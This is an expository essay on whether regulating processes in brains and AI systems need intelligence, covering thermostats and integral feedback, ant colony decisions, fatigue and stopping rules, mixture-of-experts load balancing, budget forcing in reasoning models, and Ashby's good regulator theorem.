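# Blind regulators and intelligent controllers: does control in a cognitive system need intelligence?

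## What regulating, controlling and being intelligent mean

In a brain or an AI system, some processes govern others. They determine when a task stops, what gets attention and which of two conflicting goals takes priority. Psychologists call the human version executive control, meaning the functions that bring thought and action into line with goals. Hormones and simple feedback loops can also change what many other processes do, though neither understands anything. So how much intelligence the governing part needs is an open question, even though the term "executive control" suggests a part of the mind that surveys the situation and decides.

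"Blind regulator" and "intelligent controller" are working labels, not established terms, for the two ends of a range. A blind regulator follows a fixed or slowly adapting rule, without representing what the regulated activity is about or comparing options. An intelligent controller is a part that represents a goal, models what it controls, and chooses among options by their expected results. Most real systems fall in between.

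### The feedback loop

Regulation means keeping a variable or a state within a wanted range despite disturbances, which are anything outside the regulator that pushes the variable away from where it should be. A thermostat is the usual example. Its sensor measures the room's temperature, and its dial fixes the set point, say 20 degrees, which is the value the loop pushes the variable towards. The device subtracts the reading from the set point to get the error. At 18 degrees the error is two degrees and the heater goes on. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the heater goes off. This is a loop because the action changes the same quantity that the sensor measures.

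A boiler on a timer has no such loop, so it runs for its set hour however hot or cold the room is. The thermostat compensates for an open window without any information about windows, because any disturbance that matters changes the temperature. Switching on and off is the crudest response to an error, and engineers also make the action proportional to the error or to its running total.

*Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) compares an electronic temperature controller with a mammal, whose body contains the same arrangement. In the controller, one voltage represents the measured temperature, another represents the desired temperature, and an amplifier compares them. In the mammal, temperature-sensitive neurons throughout the body measure the temperature, and clusters of cells in the hypothalamus do roughly what the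 amplifier does. Blood vessels in the skin narrow or widen in response, and for larger errors the animal shivers or sweats. It can also walk into the sun, but this is a different sort of action because the animal has to find a sunny spot first.

Some writers define control more narrowly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and also requires a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat alone would not meet this definition, because the householder sets the goal, but the householder and thermostat together would. The definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to work out what people stand to lose to AI. But by making goal-setting part of control, it partly settles in advance whether control needs intelligence. In the wider sense, which leaves that question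 open, one process controls another when it determines what the other does, and regulation is control that keeps something within a range.

### Four properties that come apart

The picture of an intelligent controller combines four properties: control sits in one part of the system, something in that part represents the goal, something models the process being controlled, and the part compares options before it acts. Real systems can have some of these properties without the others, so finding one doesn't show that the rest are present.

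| Case | Single location | Represented goal | Model of the process | Comparison of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central timer | yes | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | yes, as a set point | no | no |
| Heating computer that calculates boiler time from a house's heat loss | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Learner with a table of past rewards | yes | only as a reward signal | no | yes |
| Harvester ants adjusting their foraging | no | no | no | no |
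| House-hunting ants choosing a nest | no | only as each ant's standard | no | yes, by the colony |
| Planner | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The column for models depends on what counts as one. In a thin sense a model is any set of internal states that correspond to states of something else, and then even the thermostat has one, since its reading corresponds to the temperature. The table uses a more demanding sense, in which the system can use those states to work out what would follow from an action or event. The heating computer does this, but it solves one equation and gets one answer, so it has nothing to compare. The learner with a table is the reverse. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe an agent that records which rewards followed each action after each observation, and nine times in ten takes the action with the best record. It compares actions without any picture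 of why one pays better. (Whether that already counts as search, which means generating several options, scoring each and keeping the best, is a further matter.)

Harvester ants in the deserts of the American Southwest have control that is both spread out and blind. A forager loses water in the dry air, and the colony gets water back from the fats in the seeds she brings home, so the number of ants outside should follow the food supply. Yet no ant makes any overall assessment of the food, according to *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*. What the waiting ants have to go on is contact with returning foragers. In the mathematical model of Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard (2018), in *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system*, these contacts feed a stimulus *s* that behaves like a leaky running total:

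ds/dt = −s/τ + kλ

Here λ is the stream of incoming foragers, k is the amount each of them adds to *s*, and τ sets how slowly *s* decays. When *s* is high enough, ants leave the nest. If it is very high, the model saturates and departures fall again, as they would in a crowded entrance. Because each forager stays out until she finds a seed, frequent returns indicate that seeds are easy to find, and more ants leave in response. The model captures the range of foraging behaviour that Pagliara and colleagues recorded at colonies in New Mexico over three summers.

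Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, tested whether an ant colony can choose between nests when no single ant compares them. They glued a radio tag half a millimetre across to every worker in six colonies of *Temnothorax albipennis*, destroyed each colony's nest and offered two new ones, one dark, which these ants prefer, and one light. Automatic doors read the tags and controlled which nests each ant could enter. In one treatment, an ant that had entered either nest could not enter the other, so no ant could compare them. In the control treatment, every ant could visit both. The median time to a decision was 38 minutes in both treatments. The three colonies whose new nests were far apart all chose the dark one under both treatments. When the nests were close together, most colonies split between them,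 and the only one that did not was a colony whose ants could not compare the nests.

With only six colonies, a modest benefit from individual comparison could have gone unnoticed, but the result fits a simple account in which each ant accepts or rejects a nest by her own standard. Ants that accept a nest recruit others to it, while those that reject it keep searching, so the better nest fills faster. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* describes something similar in honeybees, whose food sources in effect compete for foragers although no bee compares them. Whether a system compares options can therefore depend on the level at which one looks, since the ant colony compares nests even though individual ants need not.

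### When to give up

A system that has not solved the problem it is working on must at some point stop or switch to something else. That decision can show both ends of the range, from blind regulation to intelligent control.

In the blind version, the system has a fatigue variable that rises with time spent on the problem. The higher it is, the more likely a switch becomes. The mechanism uses only this variable, which carries no information about the problem itself, so fatigue rises as fast when the system is one step from the solution as when it is repeating the same steps.

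Something close to this exists in animals. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* describes a timeout in harvester ants: if no forager returns for long enough, 20 minutes in the example given, no more ants leave. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) traced a comparable rule through the brain of the larval zebrafish. They held the fish in gel with its tail free and projected stripes beneath it that moved in response to its swimming, so that it seemed to travel forward. When they cut this link, the fish first swam harder and then stopped for tens of seconds. Neurons that release norepinephrine drive both phases. To stop the swimming, norepinephrine acts on astroglia, which are non-neuronal brain cells. The astroglia release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the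 cells, and the adenosine excites neurons that suppress swimming. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, reduced the stopping but did not affect the harder swimming. The fish stops in response to failure, not just elapsed time, so it uses a little more information than a timer does. But nothing in the known pathway estimates whether another minute of swimming would be worthwhile.

Human fatigue is less purely blind. In the model of *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, the value of accepting an offer of work is

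R − (RF + UF) · k · E²

where R is the reward, E the effort, and k a person's general dislike of effort. RF is fatigue that rest can remove, and UF is fatigue that builds up regardless. The fatigue terms rise and fall by a simple rule, but they then enter a calculation that weighs reward against cost. A blind variable can thus be one input to a comparison.

In the other version of the case, a planner estimates the value of continuing. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, set out what such an estimate needs for a reasoning model, an AI model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It needs two probabilities at each point: the chance that the answer the model would give now is correct, and the chance that its final answer will be correct. The second minus the first is the expected gain from continuing. Suppose the chances are 0.6 now and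 0.7 at the end, and a correct answer has a value of 100. Continuing then has an expected value of 10, and the planner should continue if the disadvantage of the extra work is less than that. An estimate of final success alone is not enough to decide, because 0.7 would be an improvement on a current chance of 0.6 but a decline from 0.8.

The gap can be negative. Zhou and colleagues looked at 379 points where a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and found that letting it continue lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with most of the loss in a few problems. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports the opposite error: models often drop a promising line of thought too early, and do so more often on harder problems. A good planner that weighs the two chances would have to avoid both errors, but neither finding shows that a model contains such a planner.

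*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests that a person who fails quickly may have judged that further work had little value, while a model continues to treat the search as promising. Both might estimate the same gain from another step but value the step differently, since a person also counts the time and effort. To measure how much extra computation helps a model, the paper proposes randomly varying the amount it gets on the same problems.

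In ordinary conditions, a system controlled by a fatigue variable may be hard to tell apart from a planner, because a well-tuned rate of tiring will stop work at about the right time on a typical problem. The two behave differently when the value of continuing changes but the elapsed time does not. For example, if both receive reliable proof that the problem has no solution, the planner stops at once, while the other system continues until its fatigue variable reaches the stopping level. However, the planner also needs time to estimate the value of continuing. If a further planner must decide when to stop estimating, the explanation begins to rely on a homunculus, an inner agent that already has the ability being explained.

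### What intelligence is, and why it comes in degrees

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and sends back actions. They point out that this is the engineer's scheme of a controller and a plant (whatever the controller acts on) under different names.

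They also gave the definition a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight. The sum includes all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within that limit. Simple environments count most, but an agent needs to do well in very many of them to score highly.

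The result is a scale rather than a yes-or-no test, and Legg and Hutter place several agents on it. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it plays chess superbly but does nothing else. The learner with a table scores higher than Deep Blue because it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. A learner that looks two steps ahead scores higher still, which they illustrate with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a little each turn, while climbing earns nothing until the ride down, which earns much more. An agent that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random move. AIXI is at the top of the scale. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and future, and no computer could run it. By the same reasoning, a thermostat belongs far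 down the scale with Deep Blue.

The measure depends only on how well an agent performs, whereas the four properties describe how it works. A planner with a bad model of the world has all four properties but may still do worse than a simple rule that happens to suit its environment.

The definition's exact formula is not computable. It also depends on which reference computer is used to measure program length, and *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a suitable choice can make any software agent come out as optimal. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a deeper assumption, that success in different environments can be put on a common scale. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six families of definition and finds none that is widely agreed on. These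 are strong objections to using the formula to measure intelligence. They do much less damage to the verbal definition, which is enough for saying that a dog is more intelligent than a thermostat because it can handle a wider range of situations.

Poth and colleagues object for a different reason, that the definition covers little about body and surroundings. They propose understanding intelligent behaviour as adaptive control that comes from accurate prediction, including prediction that carries over to new settings. In one of their examples, a rat at the fork of a maze first explores both arms on foot. Once it has learned the layout, it pauses at the fork, and cells in its hippocampus become active as if it were already running down an arm, so it tries the options without walking down them. Their account describes an intelligent controller well, but it defines intelligence as a kind of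 control, which would not imply that all control is intelligent.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about control often mix up claims about what control requires, claims about brains and claims about AI. The decision to give up is an example of how these claims differ.

Mathematics and counterexamples can answer questions about necessity, such as whether a system must estimate the value of continuing in order to stop at sensible times. A thermostat controls temperature without intelligence, so not all control needs intelligence. The remaining questions are how much intelligence each task needs and which of the four properties it requires.

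Experiments are needed to find out whether people, or fish, actually make such an estimate. Evolution may have produced a planner where a timer would have been enough, or kept a timer where a planner would do better. Ants that choose well without a central chooser are evidence of what is possible, but very weak evidence of how a human brain is organised.

General AI means AI systems, existing or future, that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Will training tend to produce a planner inside such a system, and should developers build one in? Neither answer follows from the facts about brains. Training may produce a planner that nobody designed. An engineer may prefer a crude limit on working time because it is easy to inspect, even if a planner would waste less effort.

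## How a process can regulate without understanding

A crude rule is easy to inspect because it uses so little information. A thermostat's rule computes an action from one number, the error, by simple arithmetic. With a small addition, the rule can cancel a disturbance that the regulator never measures. Developers now use a rule of this kind to train some of the largest language models.

### Proportional and integral feedback

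A quantity x, such as the water level in a tank, loses 1 unit at every step through a leak. A regulator adds an amount u at every step, so x changes by u − 1. The regulator measures only x.

Proportional feedback makes the action proportional to the present error, which is the set point minus x:

u = 0.5 × error

Suppose x starts at its set point. The error is zero, so the regulator adds nothing and x falls by 1. Now the error is 1, the regulator adds 0.5, and x falls by another 0.5. The next falls are 0.25 and 0.125, and x settles 2 below the set point. At that level the regulator adds 0.5 × 2 = 1, which exactly offsets the leak. x cannot settle any higher, because with a smaller error the regulator would add less than the leak removes.

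The steady error equals the leak divided by the gain (the factor 0.5). A gain of 1 would leave x only 1 below the set point, but no value of the gain removes the error completely, and too high a gain is worse than a low one. With a gain of 3 and a regulator that can also drain the tank, x goes from 1 below the set point to 1 above it at the next step, then 3 below, then 5 above.

Integral feedback adds a memory. The regulator keeps a running sum, which grows by 0.1 × error at each step, and uses it as well:

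u = 0.5 × error + running sum

Starting from the level where proportional feedback got stuck, the numbers develop like this:

| Step | Error | Running sum | Action u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| 10 | −0.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The sum keeps growing while x is below the set point. It overshoots slightly, and x is too high between steps 10 and 20, though by less than 0.1. The sum can stay constant only when the error is zero. The proportional part is then also zero, so the sum alone has to offset the leak, and it settles at 1, the size of the leak. If the leak doubled, x would settle 4 below the set point under proportional feedback alone. With the sum included, the sum would rise to 2 and the error would again go to zero. The regulator ends up holding a number equal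 to the leak without having measured the leak. The next section discusses whether that number counts as a model.

Hou and Yurtsever (2026) explain in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* that the sum is also less sensitive to noise. Suppose the measured error flips between +1 and −1 at every step. The proportional part swings u between +0.5 and −0.5, in response to a fluctuation that is over by the time the action takes effect. The sum moves only between 0 and 0.1, because each error cancels the one before it. Engineers often add a derivative term, which responds to the change in the error since the last step. With the same gain as the proportional part, the derivative term would swing twice as far on this noise. The three terms make up PID control, the most widely used kind of feedback control in industry.

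### Balancing the experts in a language model

Many layers of a mixture-of-experts language model each contain a set of smaller networks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then train on more data and attract still more tokens, while the others hardly learn.

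The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that developers add to the training objective. Hou and Yurtsever classify this as a proportional mechanism. Ordinary training keeps pushing the model towards favourite experts, much as the leak keeps draining the tank, so a stronger penalty reduces the imbalance but never eliminates it. A strong penalty also interferes with learning to predict text.

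Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, took the correction out of the training objective. Each expert gets a bias, initially zero, which the router adds to the expert's score when it selects experts. After every batch of training data, the program counts the tokens cᵢ that each expert received, compares them with the average c̄, and updates the bias:

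bᵢ ← bᵢ + 0.001 × sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

The rule raises an expert's bias by 0.001 if its load is below average and lowers it by the same amount if its load is above average. The bias affects which experts the router selects, but not how much weight a selected expert's output gets (*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, 2026). The rule uses no information about what the tokens mean or what any expert is good at.

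This is integral feedback, because the bias is a running sum (of the signs of past errors, not their sizes). Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, gives a simple case in which the router scores one expert 0.1 higher than another on every token. Their loads even out once the favored expert's bias has fallen to about 0.1 below the other's. This takes about 50 batches, with one bias falling and the other rising by 0.001 per batch. The gap between the biases comes to match the gap in scores that it has to cancel, just as the sum in the tank came to match the leak.

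Wang and colleagues measured imbalance by how far the busiest expert exceeded its fair share. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the excess was 72% with an auxiliary loss and 4% with the bias rule. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it was 52% and 4%. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, also improved slightly with the bias rule, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger. With a step size of 0.0001, the biases adapted too slowly early in training, and with 0.01 they fluctuated too much later. Making the step proportional to the error improved balance slightly but did not improve predictions, so Wang and colleagues kept the fixed step.

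DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, used the bias rule as its main balancing method. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it also kept a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within single sequences. Its successor uses the same combination, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Hernanz reports that most recent open models have adopted the bias rule.

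Developers have since improved on the fixed step. The Chinese model Kimi K3 uses Quantile Balancing, which *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Every token in a batch has a cutoff score that an expert must exceed to be selected. The method uses the gaps between an expert's scores and these cutoffs to calculate the bias that would have given the expert its fair share of that batch, then applies that bias to the next batch. This is more than counting because the method, like the heating computer in the previous section, calculates what a setting would do before applying it, though it still takes no account of what the tokens are about.

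*ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, keeps the counting but makes the correction grow with the error, and adds an extra correction whenever an imbalance is getting worse. The team compared the methods on models with 18.9 billion parameters whose routers select 3 of 768 experts. In the worst layer at the worst moment, the busiest expert received about 212 times its fair share under DeepSeek's rule, 32 times under Quantile Balancing and 16 times under ID Balancing. But the three models predicted text almost equally well, so the improvement is mainly in how efficiently and stably training runs. In a test with a much higher learning rate, Quantile Balancing kept the tighter balance.

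Hou and Yurtsever use a running sum of the errors, with no proportional part. This works because an expert's load depends directly on its current bias. In the tank, where x carries over from one step to the next, the same rule would make x swing more and more widely around the set point. A feedback rule can therefore be blind to what it regulates, but an engineer still needs to know what kind of system it is for.

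### Diffuse modulation and where goals come from

The expert biases change which parts of a network are used, without carrying any of the content. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin do something comparable in the brain. The physicist Claudius Gros calls their influence diffusive control. It is a case of diffuse modulation, in which one signal reaches many units at once and changes how they work without changing what any one of them computes.

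Gros (2010), in *Cognition and Emotion*, defines the idea with a simple model of a neuron:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βr − θ)))

Here r is the total input from other neurons, θ is a threshold, and β is a gain that sets how steeply the output rises with the input. Gros calls control cognitive if its signal adds to r like any other input, and modulatory if the signal changes β or θ instead. For example, when θ is 0 and β is 1, inputs of 1 and −1 produce outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. Raising β to 3 changes the outputs to 0.95 and 0.05. The neuron now separates the two inputs more sharply, although the signal that raised β contained no information about either of them.

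Modulatory control is diffusive when it affects a whole region and cannot pick out single neurons. Anatomy suggests that dopamine works this way. The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, has only about 7,200 dopamine cells, but each has some 370,000 synapses, according to the figures Gros cites.

Such signals can also guide learning. Gros (2008), in *Complex Adaptive Dynamical Systems, a Primer*, separates the fast variables of a cognitive system, such as the firing of its neurons, from slow ones, such as thresholds and learning rates. He defines a diffusive control signal as one that adjusts the slow variables across an extended region. One of his examples is learning from mistakes. After an unfavourable action, a broadcast signal weakens all the synapses that were active beforehand. The system doesn't have to identify which synapse was at fault, because those that repeatedly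 take part in mistakes will weaken the most.

*Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (Gros, 2009) distinguishes neutral from emotional diffusive control. Neutral control switches on automatically under certain conditions, regardless of how often it has done so before. Emotional control has an inborn preferred level of activity, and departures from that level produce reward or punishment signals from which the system learns what to do. Gros illustrates the difference with a network that generates its own activity and receives sensory input. When enough of its units detect that the input has influenced them, a control unit sends out a signal that adjusts the connections from the senses. This control is neutral as described, but it would become emotional if the system also had a preferred rate for these signals, so that it got "bored"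 when they were too rare and "stressed" when they never stopped.

Gros admits there was no direct clinical evidence for his link between activity levels and reward. He supports it with the example of anger, which he says people generally try to reduce and are content to be rid of. This claim is doubtful as a general rule, because angry people often look for more reasons to be angry.

He argues more broadly that reasoning helps in pursuing a goal but cannot select the primary one, and that without emotions an advanced cognitive system would be left "goal-less stranded and disoriented". He also argues that an animal cannot calculate which actions will maximise its lifetime fitness, because it has too little information, computing power and time. A Stone Age band looking for a home could try to estimate the game, the edible roots and the risk of forest fires for months ahead, but in practice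 it would go where the land looked welcoming, a judgement that takes moments and is often good enough.

A process that only works out means to an end must get the end from somewhere, but that source need not be a diffusive signal. A person sets the thermostat's dial, and a programmer gives a chess program its aim of winning. Gros accepted the chess example but thought that human-level AI built only on logical reasoning and a survival instinct was probably impossible. Current language models are evidence against the idea that human-level AI needs emotional control as he defines it. They do a wide range of expert work with goals that come from training and users' instructions. Although they contain representations of emotions, their developers did not give them an inborn preferred level of arousal. Rewards in training do part of what emotional control does, but people or other programs define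 those rewards from outside.

### Minsky's B-brain

A neuromodulator carries the same crude signal to many neurons. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a more selective supervisor in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He imagined a brain with two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain senses and influences only the A-brain.

The B-brain recognises general patterns in the A-brain's activity and applies general remedies. If the A-brain keeps repeating itself, the B-brain makes it stop and do something else. If the A-brain is focusing too much on details, the B-brain moves it to a higher-level view. It can do this without any idea of what the work is about. Minsky compared it to a management consultant who can assess how a client works without understanding the client's profession.

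A very simple B-brain for a reasoning model could be a program that compares the last hundred words of the model's reasoning with everything before them, and interrupts if it finds a match. This program uses more information than the fatigue variable in the previous section. But Minsky also allowed the B-brain to learn, and to predict what the A-brain would do. A B-brain with those abilities would be close to being an intelligent controller, though it would learn about the A-brain rather than the world.

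He also described how a B-brain might mistakenly interrupt an A-brain that is adding a long column of numbers, because the task requires repeating the same steps and repetition is usually a sign of trouble. To tell whether the A-brain is stuck or just doing a repetitive task, the B-brain would need some information about what the A-brain is trying to do.

### Making a model reason for longer

An even simpler supervisor reacts only to length. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to let a language model benefit from longer reasoning, as OpenAI's o1 did. They trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, then controlled the length of its reasoning with two rules, which they called budget forcing. If the reasoning exceeds a limit, the program inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage, and the model has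 to answer. If the model produces that marker too soon, the program suppresses it and appends the word "Wait", and the model keeps reasoning.

With this method, accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems, rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two correct answers. When "Wait" does help, it is probably because the model has learned from its training text what usually follows the word, such as a second look at an earlier step. The program makes the model reason for longer, but the model does any checking.

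Later tests were less favourable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that appending "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems the model repeated its earlier answer, and on some it switched back and forth between answers. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that further reasoning can make a model abandon a correct answer. Most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from the other half of the method, which limits the length of the reasoning. A tight limit made the model worse, so relaxing the limit looked like an improvement.

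Training is more effective than budget forcing. *It's Not That Simple* contrasts budget forcing with models like o1, which are trained by reinforcement learning to use more computation. These models learn when to continue, so the decision can depend on the problem. Budget forcing remains a minimal demonstration, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents it as a forerunner of a more ambitious approach that uses computation for evolutionary search.

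### Where blind regulation fails

A blind rule depends on conditions that it does not check. Suppose the regulator of the leaking tank has settled, with its running sum at 1, and its pump then weakens so that it can add at most 0.8 per step. The level x now falls by 0.2 per step, and the sum keeps growing even though the pump cannot add any more. After 50 steps, x is 10 below the set point and the sum has reached 25.5. If someone then repairs the pump, the regulator adds 5 + 25.5 = 30.5 in a single step, and x jumps to 19.5 above the set point. Engineers call this integral windup and can prevent it by freezing the sum whenever the pump is at its limit, but a person has to anticipate the problem first.

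Load balancing has produced similar failures. Many developers have switched to Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights). Hernanz tested it on small models and found that, early in training, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received on average four to seven times its fair share of tokens. The inputs to that layer's router had become so similar that the router gave the same experts high scores for all tokens, and the biases took hundreds of steps to compensate. Subtracting the average input removed the overload and barely affected the model's predictions. The bias rule could not have produced this remedy, because it can only raise or lower the biases.

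Switching the regulation off after a model is trained can also be unsafe. Developers often freeze a finished model's biases when they train it further on new data. When Jin and colleagues did this with a model that selects 10 of 768 experts, the busiest expert stayed at seven to eight times its fair share of the load. Very small updates to the biases reduced this to about 2.4 times, with almost no loss in prediction quality.

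A rule can also keep its variable on target and still miss the goal, because the variable is only a proxy for what matters. Developers balance experts partly so that no computer chip has to wait for another. But if several experts share a chip, the chip's total load matters, and the individual experts need not be equally busy. A chip also handles a small portion of the data at a time, so the balance within each portion matters too. In one of Neitemeier and colleagues' models, the busiest expert was only 44% above its fair share over a full training step, but it had about six times its fair share within the small portions. Imbalances in different portions had cancelled out in the total.

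Balancing a model's experts can conflict with what the model has already learned. Hou and Yurtsever trained an existing model further on computer code. The bias-based methods balanced its experts far better than an auxiliary loss did, and the model learned to predict the new code equally well under all the methods. But with the bias-based methods, its perplexity on its earlier data was higher than with the auxiliary loss (6.28 versus 6.07), and its score on a programming test was lower (13% versus 19%). Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the biases sent tokens to experts the router would not have chosen, and that training on those tokens overwrote some of what the experts had learned.

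The most basic limit of feedback is that it lacks foresight and responds only to errors that already exist. In another of Hou and Yurtsever's experiments, the training data changed from books to code at step 16,500. The experimenters had chosen that step in advance, but no balancing rule used this information. The method with the best balance before the change had a burst of imbalance right after it, because its biases fitted the old data so closely. It recovered quickly. In the model with the most experts, the busiest expert ended 40% above its fair share under this method, compared with 80% under DeepSeek's rule.

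Foresight is also central to a dispute about the human mind. The bloggers SlimeMoldTimeMold proposed that psychology rests on feedback loops, which they call governors. Each governor has a set point for something like food or warmth, emotions are the error signals, and the governors compete to control what the person does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, agrees in *Re SMTM* that such loops exist and matter, but objects that the proposal explains too much with one mechanism. For example, people sometimes skip a drink now so that they won't need a toilet later. At that moment the bladder's error is zero, so its governor has nothing to correct. Something else must predict the later need and connect it with the drink.

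A defender of the theory could add a governor that responds to the predicted state of the bladder. That might well work, but the prediction would have to come from a part that can link a drink now to discomfort in an hour. The feedback loop would then be only part of the explanation. Byrnes also points out that people learn many things, such as how to spell, that serve no particular governor.

Even hunger does not fit the thermostat's design very well, though it seems an ideal case for the theory. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus become more active when an empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, and less active in response to hormones from a full gut and from fat cells. These neurons affect pain tolerance, heat production and the motivation to eat. Byrnes counts this as feedback in a broad sense, but finds no clear set point and no single place where the brain subtracts a measured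 value from a desired one. This is a weaker objection than the one about foresight, because a loop can regulate well without keeping its set point as a separate signal.

Byrnes's last distinction is between kinds of problem. A body can sweat too much or too little, so a feedback loop can approach the right amount by small corrections. Winning at chess or building a company, however, involves planning and trying out different strategies. A chess player who always made the move that most reduced some present error would never sacrifice a queen to force checkmate three moves later. In his account, the feedback loops contribute innate reward signals, and a learning system with an understanding of the world works out how to act on them.

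## Whether a good regulator must contain a model

The leaking tank's regulator ended up storing a number equal to the leak, although it had never measured the leak. Several mathematical results suggest that this was no coincidence, and that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. If that were true in the demanding sense of "model", a blind regulator could never be a good one. Whether the results show this depends on each proof's assumptions and its definition of "model".

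### How many responses a regulator needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out a minimum requirement in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose six different disturbances can occur and a regulator has two possible responses. The letters show the outcome of each combination.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 |
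|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | a | b | c | d | e | f |
| Response 2 | d | e | f | a | b | c |

No response gives two disturbances the same outcome, so each letter appears only once in each row. With two responses, at most two disturbances can lead to the same outcome, one through each response, so six disturbances lead to at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 outcomes. The regulator can reach this minimum by giving response 1 to D1, D2 and D3 and response 2 to the rest, so that only a, b and c occur. It would need six responses to produce the same outcome every time. Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety.

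The law requires very little knowledge. The regulator must receive some information about the disturbance, because it must react differently to different disturbances, but a list with six entries is enough to choose the reaction. The law also depends on the condition about outcomes. Thick walls, for example, keep the indoor temperature nearly the same on many different nights without any response.

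*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) presents Ashby's law of requisite variety as a requirement that regulator and system have similar variety, which goes further than Ashby's argument. A thermostat with two states can keep a room comfortable in weather with countless states, because comfort is a range and many kinds of weather call for the same response.

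### The good regulator theorem

Ashby later tried to prove much more, together with the engineer Roger Conant. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe regulation with three variables. S is what happens in the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which depends only on S and R. Each value of S has a fixed probability, and a set of probabilities p(R | S) describes how the regulator responds to it. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

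H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more spread out. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from S to R, so it always responds to the same event in the same way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

To see how the proof works, suppose a day is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot. The regulator always makes the room comfortable on mild and hot days, but on cold days it tosses a coin to decide whether to heat the room, which makes it comfortable, or wait, which leaves it chilly. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero. More generally, moving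 probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore cannot let the same state of S lead sometimes to one outcome and sometimes to another.

The regulator can still choose at random between responses that have the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Removing it leaves the entropy unchanged and assigns exactly one response to each S, which gives the mapping h.

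Conant and Ashby concluded from this result that designers of regulators must make models, and that the brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. The proof does not support so broad a conclusion. The mathematical physicist John Baez and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth both pointed out that it covers only the simplest optimal regulators, although the paper's title refers to every good regulator. Conant and Ashby concede this in their comments on the theorem. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters works perfectly well, and the proof does not rule out similarly harmless randomness in a brain.

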